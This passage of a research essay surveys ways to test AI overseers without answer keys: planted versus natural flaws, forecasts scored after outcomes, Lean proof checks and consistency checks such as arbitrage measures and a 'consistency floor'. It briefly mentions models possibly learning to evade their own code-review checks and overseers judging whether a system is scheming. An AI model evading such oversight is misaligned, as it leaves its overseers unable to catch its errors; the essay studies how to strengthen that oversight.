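A reviewer may be able to tell that someone has altered the work but not what is wrong with it. An audience member raised this objection at Leike's 2023 talk, and Leike thought it was unclear how serious the problem would be in practice. A model that helps the evaluator might recognise what a request to insert a flaw typically produces, which is not the skill the trial is meant to measure. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a test of whether models can find several security holes in one program, warns of a similar clue, a sudden change of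 style where a model has inserted a hole.

Researchers have looked for such traces. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell tampered code from untampered code, and small models struggled. *WitnessGym* (2026) compared 700 planted bugs with 700 historical bugs of similar size from the same projects. Two AI judges that were not told which were which found the two sets very similar. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its planted bugs from natural ones.

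These results answer the objection about traces, but they don't show that planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones. Two bugs can look equally natural to a judge who is shown where they are, even if one is much harder to find.

Requiring an explanation also helps. Mahmud checked whether reviewers that flagged a faulty design had named the real fault. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained only 41%. Researchers could also include copies with harmless edits. If an overseer objects to these as often as to damaging edits, it is detecting the edits rather than the flaws.

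#### Flaws that nobody thinks to plant

Testers can only plant flaws they have thought of. In security work, this restricts planting to known types of weakness, and *Beyond Single Bugs* notes that its list leaves out logic errors specific to a particular application. Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls and doubtful interpretations because these are hard to score. Yet the "huge leap" that Viet Nguyen criticised in the AI-written machine-learning paper was a doubtful interpretation.

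Using models to plant the flaws makes it easy to produce many, but it can narrow the range of flaws further. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the models that wrote and vetted their errors may miss the same kinds of errors as the models under test. The planted errors would then over-represent mistakes that models can detect, and the detection rate would overstate how well reviewers catch the errors that matter to experts.

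Omissions are a partial exception, because deleting a sentence is easy even though noticing its absence is hard. Litvak's benchmark shows that researchers can plant omissions, but researchers can only delete what the authors included. Deletion can't reproduce the gap left when the authors never thought of a necessary experiment.

#### Errors that survive earlier checks

Unlike a bug planted by a contractor, a natural flaw in finished work has already escaped its author's notice. If the author is an AI system, training on human approval has also selected for errors that reviewers miss.

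A test of a later OpenAI code reviewer hints at how much this may matter. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) ran the reviewer on problems people had already identified in the company's code. It caught a larger share of them in code written by people than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding system, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. The difference could reflect different kinds of bugs. The team watches for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks, but says there is no clean, direct way to measure this.

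#### Making planted flaws more realistic

Contractors screened the bugs for CriticGPT, and Litvak replaced the easy errors. Both steps made the flaws subtler, which makes a test better at telling strong reviewers apart but also lowers the detection rate. Litvak's figure of 71 out of 100 therefore reflects the difficulty Litvak chose as well as the model's ability. The rate for natural errors could be higher or lower, and the benchmark doesn't show which.

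Leike proposes training models to plant flaws that are as subtle and as severe as possible. This more directly addresses the worry about errors that survive review, because the training would favour flaws that the overseer misses. It would show how well the overseer copes with an adversary of a given ability, but not how often such flaws arise naturally. Leike says that it is hard to make planted flaws match the natural distribution.

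Real bugs can also serve as models for planted ones. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a system that learns to break working code from past bug fixes run in reverse. Its bugs scored up to 61.2% on the study's measure of realism, which is based on human preferences. The best method that had a model rewrite working code and kept its accidental mistakes scored 51.8%, and asking a model to insert a bug scored much lower. But every past fix is for a bug that somebody found, so undiscovered bugs have no influence on what the system plants.

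#### What would settle the question

Settling the dispute requires natural flaws found without a reviewer's help, since the ones reviewers find are likely to be easier. Mahmud's bugs qualify because simulation exposed them. Even these needed careful checking, because six of the original 120 supposed bugs turned out to be quirks of the simulator, and those six had accounted for half of all the misses.

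Researchers would then have to repeat the matched comparison on other kinds of work, with subtler planted flaws and more capable models, to see whether the ratio of the two detection rates stays about the same. If it does, they can use it as a correction. With a ratio of one half, a detection rate of 70% on planted flaws would mean 35% on natural ones, and the 14 natural flaws caught in the earlier example would imply a total of 40. But no simulator exposes the natural flaws in an overall assessment of an AI system's safety, so anyone who applied the correction there would have to assume that a ratio measured on code also holds for such assessments.

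## Using answers that the world supplies later or elsewhere

A simulator can show that a circuit is faulty after every reviewer has passed it, and an election result can show that a forecast endorsed by every expert was wrong. Because these answers come from outside the review, researchers can use them to score an overseer on questions that no expert could have graded beforehand.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, makes the general case from the history of science. Scientists have repeatedly discovered truths that nobody knew before, partly because outcomes showed which ideas solved practical problems or correctly predicted experimental results. Hubinger does not think outcomes explain all progress, since many fields advance without new experimental results and philosophy sometimes advances without any experiments.

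### Scoring verdicts after the event

To test an overseer this way, researchers ask it to judge claims whose truth will become known, such as an AI system's predictions about experiments that nobody has run yet. They record each verdict, preferably as a probability, and allow no later changes. When the results arrive, they compute a score. The usual one is the Brier score. If $p_i$ is the probability the overseer gave to claim $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false, the score over $N$ claims is

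$$BS=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Suppose an overseer gives four claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first two prove true. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, so the overseer's score, which is their average, is 0.125. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25.

Exaggerating confidence worsens an overseer's expected score under this rule. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, an overseer that reports 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21, while one that reports certainty can expect a worse score of 0.30. Researchers usually also check calibration by comparing stated probabilities with how often the claims came true. This comparison would reveal the kind of overconfidence that Bowman and colleagues found only because they had an answer key.

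These tests work only if the overseer has no prior access to the outcome. The safest approach is a live test on events that have not happened yet. The alternative is a backtest, which uses past events and restricts the overseer to information available at the time.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, show how much work it takes to keep later information from the models being tested. Their benchmark, FABench, contains 287 yes-or-no questions on subjects from economic statistics to geopolitics. The questions are posed as of July 1, 2026, after the main training data of every tested model ends. The models search the live web and an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before that date. A separate AI reviewer screens the live web pages and withholds any that contain later information or whose timing is unclear. The reviewer is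 not given the question or the answer, because a filter that knew the answer might remove genuine forecasts that happened to be right. It withheld 16% of roughly 300,000 pages. The team repeated about 3,000 of the reviews with more reasoning effort and found that 0.5% of the pages had passed despite apparently revealing later information.

### What forecasting tests find

FABench scores forecasts from 0 to 100, with 50 for a constant forecast of 0.5 and 100 for perfect forecasts. Five of the eight models that could search scored 57 to 58, and the best of them had about 31% less squared error than the constant forecast. On the 54 questions with a matching market on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, the leading models did about as well as the market price. On about a quarter of all the questions, the models on average did worse than the constant forecast.

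Live tests put the best AI systems close to the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions that are still open, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at prediction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from them. However, the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment disputes the claim for this reason in *Not So Fast*, though it sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter. The result was also close in a more recent comparison, the summer tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, where ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within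 chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

These tests measure how well a system forecasts, but an overseer's job is to judge somebody else's work. A test for overseers would present another system's forecast and reasoning and ask whether to rely on them. FABench's logs would suit such a test because they record what each model read before it answered. Wang and colleagues traced failures in those logs to three mistakes: trusting unofficial reports over newer official statements, following a public consensus that proved wrong, and applying sound evidence to the wrong case. Researchers could measure whether an overseer notices such mistakes before the outcome is known. The errors would be natural rather than planted, and the outcomes would show which forecasts were wrong.

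### Questions that nobody has answered yet

Some questions have no resolution date but may still get an answer. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 of them from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The starting pool was about three million unanswered questions from 80 of the sites. Simple rules reduced these to 33,916 that were at least two years old, had many views and votes, and had no answers at all. AI models then attempted each question and judged whether it was clear, difficult, solvable in principle and objective, which left 7,685. Human reviewers and the sites' own rankings narrowed these to the final 500.

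Without an answer key, the team built "validators", chains of AI checks meant to weed out wrong answers before people look at the rest. The main one has three stages:

1. A model reads only the answer, works out what question it seems to address, and compares that with the real question.
2. The model looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. The model judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

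Each stage repeats its check three times, and an answer must pass all three to continue. Nie and colleagues tested this by running several validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions with known answers. They hid the known answers from the validators.

| Validator | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers that it accepted | Verdicts that were correct |
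|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain prompt | 13.3% | 90.8% | 21.6% |
| o3, single correctness check | 22.0% | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| o3, three-stage chain | 31.0% | 34.4% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, three-stage chain, both must accept | 40.0% | 24.6% | 85.4% |

The last column makes the stricter validators look better than they are. The reported rates imply that only 65 of the 500 answers were right, so a validator that rejected every answer would have been correct 87% of the time, more often than any validator in the table. The first column is more useful here, and it shows that even the best validator was wrong about most of the answers it accepted.

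The team then used the three-stage chain with o3 to check eight models' answers to the unsolved questions. For 144 of the 500 questions, at least one answer passed. Experts, including some of the people who had originally asked the questions, checked the answers to 91 of these 144 and found a correct answer for ten. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist, and the validator could not look up references to check them.

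About one in ten of the checked answers was right, compared with nearly one in three on the exam. The validator may do worse on unsolved questions, but these results don't show whether it does. Showing that an answer is wrong is easier than showing that it is right, so the answers people were able to check were probably worse than average. The share would be 44% if all 53 unchecked questions had a correct answer among those accepted, and 7% if none did.

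These were 2025 models, and newer ones would presumably be better at both writing answers and validating them. The procedure is the more lasting contribution, because the validator's verdicts are on record and Nie and colleagues keep checking whether the questions have received accepted answers. Each newly accepted answer can be used to test the validator's earlier verdicts on that question.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

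A third source of answers is the method of Yin and colleagues, in which a randomly chosen specialist who cannot answer a multiple-choice question may still rule out one of its options. The accuracy formula for this method, $A=(K-1)q-(K-2)$, is easier to understand when rewritten in terms of errors. With $K$ options, a wrong answer has one chance in $K-1$ of being the option that the specialist ruled out. The system's error rate is therefore $K-1$ times the rate at which specialists catch it:

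$$1-A=(K-1)(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the share of these questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option. Suppose specialists rule out one option on each of 200 five-option questions, and the system chose the ruled-out option on 20 of them. The catch rate is 10%, so the estimated error rate is 40% and the accuracy 60%.

The multiplication also magnifies noise. To match the precision of $n$ ordinary answers, the method needs $n\,(1+(K-2)/A)$ ruled-out options. For a system that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options, that is 71 times as many. Yin and colleagues had this problem when a model sorted 496 Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. The ruled-out options gave an accuracy estimate of 10.8%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, while a smaller set of ordinary labels gave 19.4%. On medical exam questions, where the model did much better, 300 ruled-out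 options gave an estimate of 92.7%, which matched the accuracy measured with the full answer key.

The team generated the specialists' responses from answer keys, so these tests involved no human error. Real specialists would sometimes rule out the right answer, and the formula would magnify those errors too. If 5% of their rejections were wrong, a system that answered 70% of four-option questions correctly would appear to score only 61%. Fields also overlap, and a specialist may be unsure whether a case belongs to theirs. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems could still take this form. When a large service fails, for instance, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault lies in theirs.

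### What a proof checker settles

Formal proof in a language such as Lean comes closest to supplying ground truth on demand. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four things to check before trusting such a proof, especially if an AI wrote it. The first is whether the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind. The others are whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean itself. Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but the first requires somebody who understands both the mathematics and the code.

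Buzzard uses a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a statement can go wrong. In this version, $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and all $n\geq 3$. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. A mistake of this kind does little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

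This nearly happened with OpenAI's Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was the Yang–Mills theory. The proof of that theorem was valid, but the committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof then passed.

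The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect because Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, already contained a vetted statement of it. Even so, Levent Alpöge had released a proof of a generalized version, but the Lean community certified the proof of the ordinary hypothesis (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Other gaps between paper and code are larger. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers. About 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Checking what a formal theorem means can itself become an oversight problem. A company called Axiom had its AI system formally prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Understanding the formal statement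 requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had proved it.

Researchers can also use formal proofs to score overseers. They could ask an overseer to judge AI-written proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and then have someone formalize them. Three of OpenAI's papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error, so there are real mistakes to find. Researchers would need to score the verdicts carefully, because a theorem can be true even if its written proof is faulty, and failing to formalize a proof does not show that it is wrong.

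### Delay, selection and questions that never resolve

Real-world answers can be slow to arrive. A system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submission, and many important questions take years to resolve. By then, developers may have replaced both the overseer and the system it was overseeing. A backtest gives immediate scores, but it can only use events that happened after the model's training data ends, so researchers have to keep writing new questions. Hubinger is attracted to markets partly because investors reward a promising idea long before its results are in. Market prices or contradictions among an overseer's forecasts could provide an interim score, but neither is ground truth. Waiting can also be too dangerous when the claim being tested is that an AI system is safe.

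Researchers can also score only the questions that resolve, and these are not a random sample. FABench drops any question whose outcome nobody can establish. UQ drops any that a model considers too subjective to verify. Suppose a fraction $r$ of an overseer's verdicts can be scored, and its accuracy is $A_s$ on those and $A_u$ on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

$$A=rA_s+(1-r)A_u.$$

If a fifth of the verdicts can be scored and 90% of those are right, the overall accuracy could be anything from 18% to 98%. Collecting more questions, with a fifth still scorable, would make the 90% more precise but would not narrow that range. Narrowing it requires a reason to think that accuracy on the unscored verdicts ($A_u$) is close to accuracy on the scored ones ($A_s$).

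Evidence from forecasting gives some grounds for doubt. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than at ordinary ones. Newer systems may have narrowed the gap, and the institute is working on a test. Causal questions are even harder to score, because nobody can observe what the economy would have done under the party that lost. The institute's solution is to have AI systems forecast a strategy game called Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. This supplies answers to causal questions, but the researchers have to assume that the gap between causal and ordinary forecasting is similar in the game and in the real world.

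Accuracy can also vary by subject among questions that do resolve. Alexander notes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts deny that this record shows any special weakness. But an overseer with a good average score could be unreliable about AI, where people most need its judgement.

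Researchers could learn a little more by having an overseer judge many open questions that have no expected resolution date. A few will resolve anyway, and researchers can compare the overseer's accuracy on those with its accuracy on questions that were expected to resolve. If it does much worse on the unexpectedly resolved questions, that is a reason not to trust it on the ones still open. Similar accuracy would be weaker evidence in its favour, because even the unexpectedly resolved questions turned out to have answers that somebody could check.

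## Catching errors through contradictions

Even if a question never resolves, its answer must be logically consistent with the answers to related questions. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second forecast is 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and anyone can see this without knowing how Argentina will play. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using such contradictions to find mistakes in AI systems whose individual answers nobody can check.

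A consistency check is a test of whether answers obey a logical rule that correct answers must obey. It starts from a relation $P$ among questions that a person can verify, and a relation $Q$ that must then hold among the correct answers:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\Rightarrow\;Q(y_1,\dots,y_n).$$

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the questions, $y_1,\dots,y_n$ their unknown correct answers, and $Q$ a relation that the questions and their correct answers must satisfy. The tester asks the model the questions and checks whether $Q$ holds for its answers. If it doesn't, at least one answer is wrong, although the check does not show which. The tester needs to know how the questions are related, but not the answer to any of them.

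Checks for contradictions don't require correct answers, so researchers can use them on claims that they can't test by planting flaws or waiting for later events. For example, they could ask an overseer, in separate conversations, for the probability that an AI system is scheming and the probability that it is not. If the two add up to 1.3, the overseer has made a mistake, even if nobody can determine whether the system is scheming.

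### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues studied chess, where AI is already superhuman and a person cannot reliably grade a strong program's rating of a single position. They tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board should not change the rating. Playing the only legal move should not change it either, and playing the program's recommended move should barely change it.

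| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

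The number of contradictions also depended on how the team looked for them. A search algorithm that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. The share of failed checks therefore does not estimate how often a system is wrong.

The forecasting experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. They also tried telling the models to write the opposite question and answer both questions together.

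| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations | GPT-4 when told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to one | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Sports records and running totals only move one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
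| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. The instruction nearly eliminated the contradictions it targeted but did not make GPT-4 more consistent on the other rules.

In the legal experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo used data from real cases to decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. It also decided on altered versions of these suspects with better or worse criminal records. People may disagree about who deserves bail, but a worse record should not help a suspect get it. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. A different model judged whether cases involved human rights violations. Rewording a random fact seldom changed its verdict, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily changed half of its "no violation"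 verdicts to "violation".

GPT-3.5-turbo contradicted itself less in its bail decisions than in its predictions about the future, probably because it was given only a few facts about each suspect and could apply a simple rule. But a bad rule can be applied consistently, so this test would not catch a judge who refused bail to everybody.

### Measuring contradictions as betting losses

These experiments used a different measure for each rule, so the results are hard to compare or combine. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) instead uses one measure for all rules, the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

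Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation a probability of 0.6. These can be treated as the prices, in dollars, of two tickets that each pay $1 if their claim comes true. A trader who sells both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1, gaining 10 cents whatever happens. Making a guaranteed profit from inconsistent prices is called arbitrage.

At fixed prices, the trader could repeat this forever. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume a market in which prices move as people trade, and they measure the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. If the forecaster gives the event probability $a$ and its negation probability $b$, that profit is

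$$V=-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

For $a=0.5$ and $b=0.6$, the two square roots are about 0.447 and 0.548. They add up to 0.995, which gives a profit of about 0.01. When $a+b=1$, the square roots add up to exactly 1 and the profit is zero. The sum of the forecasts 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.1, but the profit is 0.057, more than five times as high, because the measure penalises inconsistency more when probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

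Paleka and colleagues applied ten rules and counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, failed more than half of the checks on an event and its negation.

Newer models still contradict themselves. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's movement in a stock's price. They divided the possible movements into four ranges and asked about all 14 events these ranges can form, each in a separate conversation. Their measure also uses guaranteed profit, but it keeps the betting prices fixed and limits the total stake. A profit of 0.02 means that at least one forecast must change by two percentage points to make the whole set consistent.

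In one set of answers, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. Correcting this by adjusting all three forecasts equally means changing each by about 0.011, which is the profit.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 fell in between, so these newer models were less consistent on this task than a model from the year before. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the questioner's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent.

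### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate ones

If more consistent forecasters are also more accurate, researchers could use consistency as an early indicator of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this on questions with known outcomes, using forecasters built from several models. They calculated the correlation between the forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

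| Measure | Correlation with error on questions from prediction sites | Correlation with error on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Event and negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probability: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison, error rate on the MMLU exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

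The conditional-probability rule predicted accuracy well on both sets, but on the news questions, models that were more consistent under the negation rule tended to be less accurate. The combined measure predicted accuracy only slightly better than an ordinary exam score, which suggests that much of the correlation arises because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A second measure, which counts how many standard deviations the forecasts are from consistency, did better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66 on the two sets when all ten rules were combined.

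Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer match, with a correlation of 0.91 between the rankings of their 15 models by consistency and by accuracy. But a ranking does not show how accurate any model is. Guaranteed profits differed across models by a factor of about 100, while the worst Brier score was only about 10% higher than the best. Andrews and Sarkar also note that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly consistent.

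#### Repairing the contradictions

Making forecasts consistent is a stronger test of the connection between consistency and accuracy, because it changes consistency while keeping the model the same. Paleka and colleagues took forecasts from GPT-4o-mini, generated the negation of each question, and moved both forecasts to the consistent values that a trader would choose, repeating the process up to four times. The average violation of the negation rule fell from 0.036 to 0.004, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201, and violations of the conditional-probability rule more than doubled. Doing the same with reworded questions improved the Brier score to 0.175. Across their experiments, the team saw no reliable gain in accuracy.

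Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) explain why with an example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second event implies the first, so it can't be more likely. The closest consistent forecasts are 45% and 45%. Changing to these improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if the true chances are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right. Moving to the closest consistent forecasts always reduces their total squared error, but it can increase the error on the question someone cares about.

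Yuan and colleagues then compared several ways of revising forecasts that GPT-5.1 made with web search. For each question from the ForecastBench benchmark, they generated related ones, such as its negation and a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. For their own method, they trained a small model to read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then revise all the forecasts together. The training rewarded accuracy and penalised contradictions.

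| Method of revision | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules that probabilities add up to one |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the closest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% |
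| Trained model, no access to the forecaster's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

Lower is better in both columns. Of the two methods that removed every contradiction, one improved accuracy less than simple averaging did, and the other made it worse. Dropping the penalty for contradictions left accuracy about the same, while hiding the reasoning removed most of the gain. So the trained model seems to have become more accurate by using the evidence behind the forecasts rather than by making the numbers agree.

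Improving a forecaster does not remove every kind of contradiction. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduced a small forecasting model's violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency rules by 15% overall, but the model became less consistent about events and their negations.

### The consistency floor

Contradictions can put an upper limit on an overseer's accuracy, though they cannot measure it. Suppose an overseer judges 100 pairs of claims, and exactly one claim in each pair is true. If it accepts both claims or rejects both in 12 of the pairs, it has made at least 12 mistakes in 200 verdicts, so its accuracy is at most 94%.

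Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, extended this reasoning to two overseers. They wanted a lower limit on the rate of false agreement, where both overseers accept the same false claim and so nothing gets flagged. This rate depends on each overseer's error rate and on how strongly their errors are correlated, but the lower limit can be calculated without knowing the error rates or the correlation.

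The method pairs each claim with its complement, such as "61 is smaller than 72" with "61 is larger than 72." Each overseer judges the two claims separately. An overseer that accepts the false claim either also accepts the true one, which is a visible contradiction called a double acceptance, or rejects the true one, which is called a flip. A flip is wrong about both claims but looks exactly like a correct pair of verdicts.

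Let $A_i$ be a double acceptance by overseer $i$ and $F_i$ a flip. The rate of false agreement is then

$$FA=P(A_1,A_2)+P(A_1,F_2)+P(F_1,A_2)+P(F_1,F_2).$$

Researchers can count how often both overseers accept both claims in a contradictory pair, $P(A_1,A_2)$, without knowing which claim is true. Gorbett and colleagues call this rate the consistency floor. In their example, two overseers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6% and researchers can confirm six of the 10 shared errors. The other four stay hidden because they involve flips, where at least one overseer accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

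#### Why unlabelled verdicts cannot give a better bound

There is also a ceiling on false agreement, which is the share of pairs in which both overseers accept at least one claim in common. Suppose that this happens in 90 of the 100 pairs. Without labels, the rate of false agreement could be anything from 6% to 90%. Gorbett and colleagues proved that no tighter bounds are possible, and the proof only requires looking at what can happen in a single pair:

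- If both overseers accept both claims, they have falsely agreed, whichever claim is false.
- If there is exactly one claim that both accept, they have falsely agreed if that claim is false but not if it is true.
- If there is no claim that both accept, they have not falsely agreed.

The verdicts do not show which claim in a pair is true. Some pairs have exactly one jointly accepted claim. If that claim is always true, only pairs in which both claims were jointly accepted count toward the rate, and the rate equals the floor. If it is always false, the rate equals the ceiling. The verdicts are consistent with both cases, so narrowing the range requires labels or an assumption about which claims are true.

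In the team's experiments with 15 open models, the typical ceiling for the models' own answers ranged from 71% to 94%, depending on the type of question, and the typical rate of false agreement ranged from 2% to 33%.

#### How consistency hides errors

If an overseer contradicts itself, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, but it can also be wrong without contradicting itself. For example, it could judge one claim in each pair of opposing claims and automatically give the other the opposite verdict. It would then never contradict itself, so the minimum error rate inferred from its contradictions would be zero whether it was right 99% of the time or 50%.

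A tester can also miss contradictions by asking related questions together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 stock questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single prompt, its contradictions almost disappeared. A consistency check reveals little unless the overseer answers each question without seeing the others.

Training can hide errors in the same way. Gorbett and colleagues compared models' answers with those of probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained some probes on both claims in each pair and others on only one. On yes-or-no questions about a passage of text, the floor certified 20% of the false agreements for one type of probe after training on one claim, but only 5% after training on both. The share of false agreements that were double flips rose from 50% to 73%. Across two types of probe and four sets of questions, training on both claims reduced the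 certified share in seven of eight comparisons.

A high certified share can be misleading too. For the models' own answers, the floor certified 71% to 98% of false agreements, partly because the models tended to say yes to everything. After the team raised the acceptance threshold so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did, the share fell to between 30% and 78%.

The floor is therefore most useful for auditing overseers that nobody has trained to be consistent. If developers select or train overseers for passing these checks, a falling floor could mean either that the overseers make fewer mistakes or that more of their mistakes are flips.

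#### When the rule itself is wrong

A contradiction proves an error only if the rule applies. If both claims in a supposedly complementary pair are true, two overseers that accept both are correct, but the floor still includes an error. Yuan and colleagues had an AI judge screen their generated questions, then inspected 50 approved groups for each type of rule by hand. They found no faulty groups, but 50 are too few to rule out a fault rate of nearly 6%. That rate could account for almost all six certified errors in the example with 100 pairs. Researchers can reduce this risk by inspecting the pairs in which both claims were accepted, since people can often tell whether two claims are complements without knowing which is true.

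This is harder for the fuzzy questions that matter most in judging AI safety. An overseer might reasonably accept both "these experiments support the conclusion" and its apparent negation, "these experiments do not support the conclusion", if it applied a stricter standard of support to the second. To rule this out, the tester would have to define "support" more precisely, and the resulting question may no longer be the one people wanted answered.

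Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not handle forecasts that influence the events they predict. If an overseer predicts that an AI system will cause harm, developers may decide not to deploy it, which would change the chance of harm. Each of two different forecasts could be accurate if people acted on it, so a difference between them would not prove either wrong.

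## Treating coherence as a sign of truth

Contradictions can prove that some answers are wrong without showing which are right. Some researchers go further and argue that, of all the ways to label a set of statements true or false, the one that is most coherent according to a model is probably correct. If so, researchers could use a method they call unsupervised elicitation to extract an answer key from the model without having any answers of their own, then score an overseer against it.

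The idea depends on models encoding whether a statement is true even when they output a falsehood, for instance because they are imitating a common misconception. Models may encode truth because keeping track of it helps them predict text.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for this information in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". It subtracts the average activations of each group, so that the ending itself no longer stands out, and then trains a probe on what is left. Let $p_i^+$ be the probability that the probe gives to the "yes" statement for question $i$, and $p_i^-$ the probability it gives to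 the "no" statement. Training minimises

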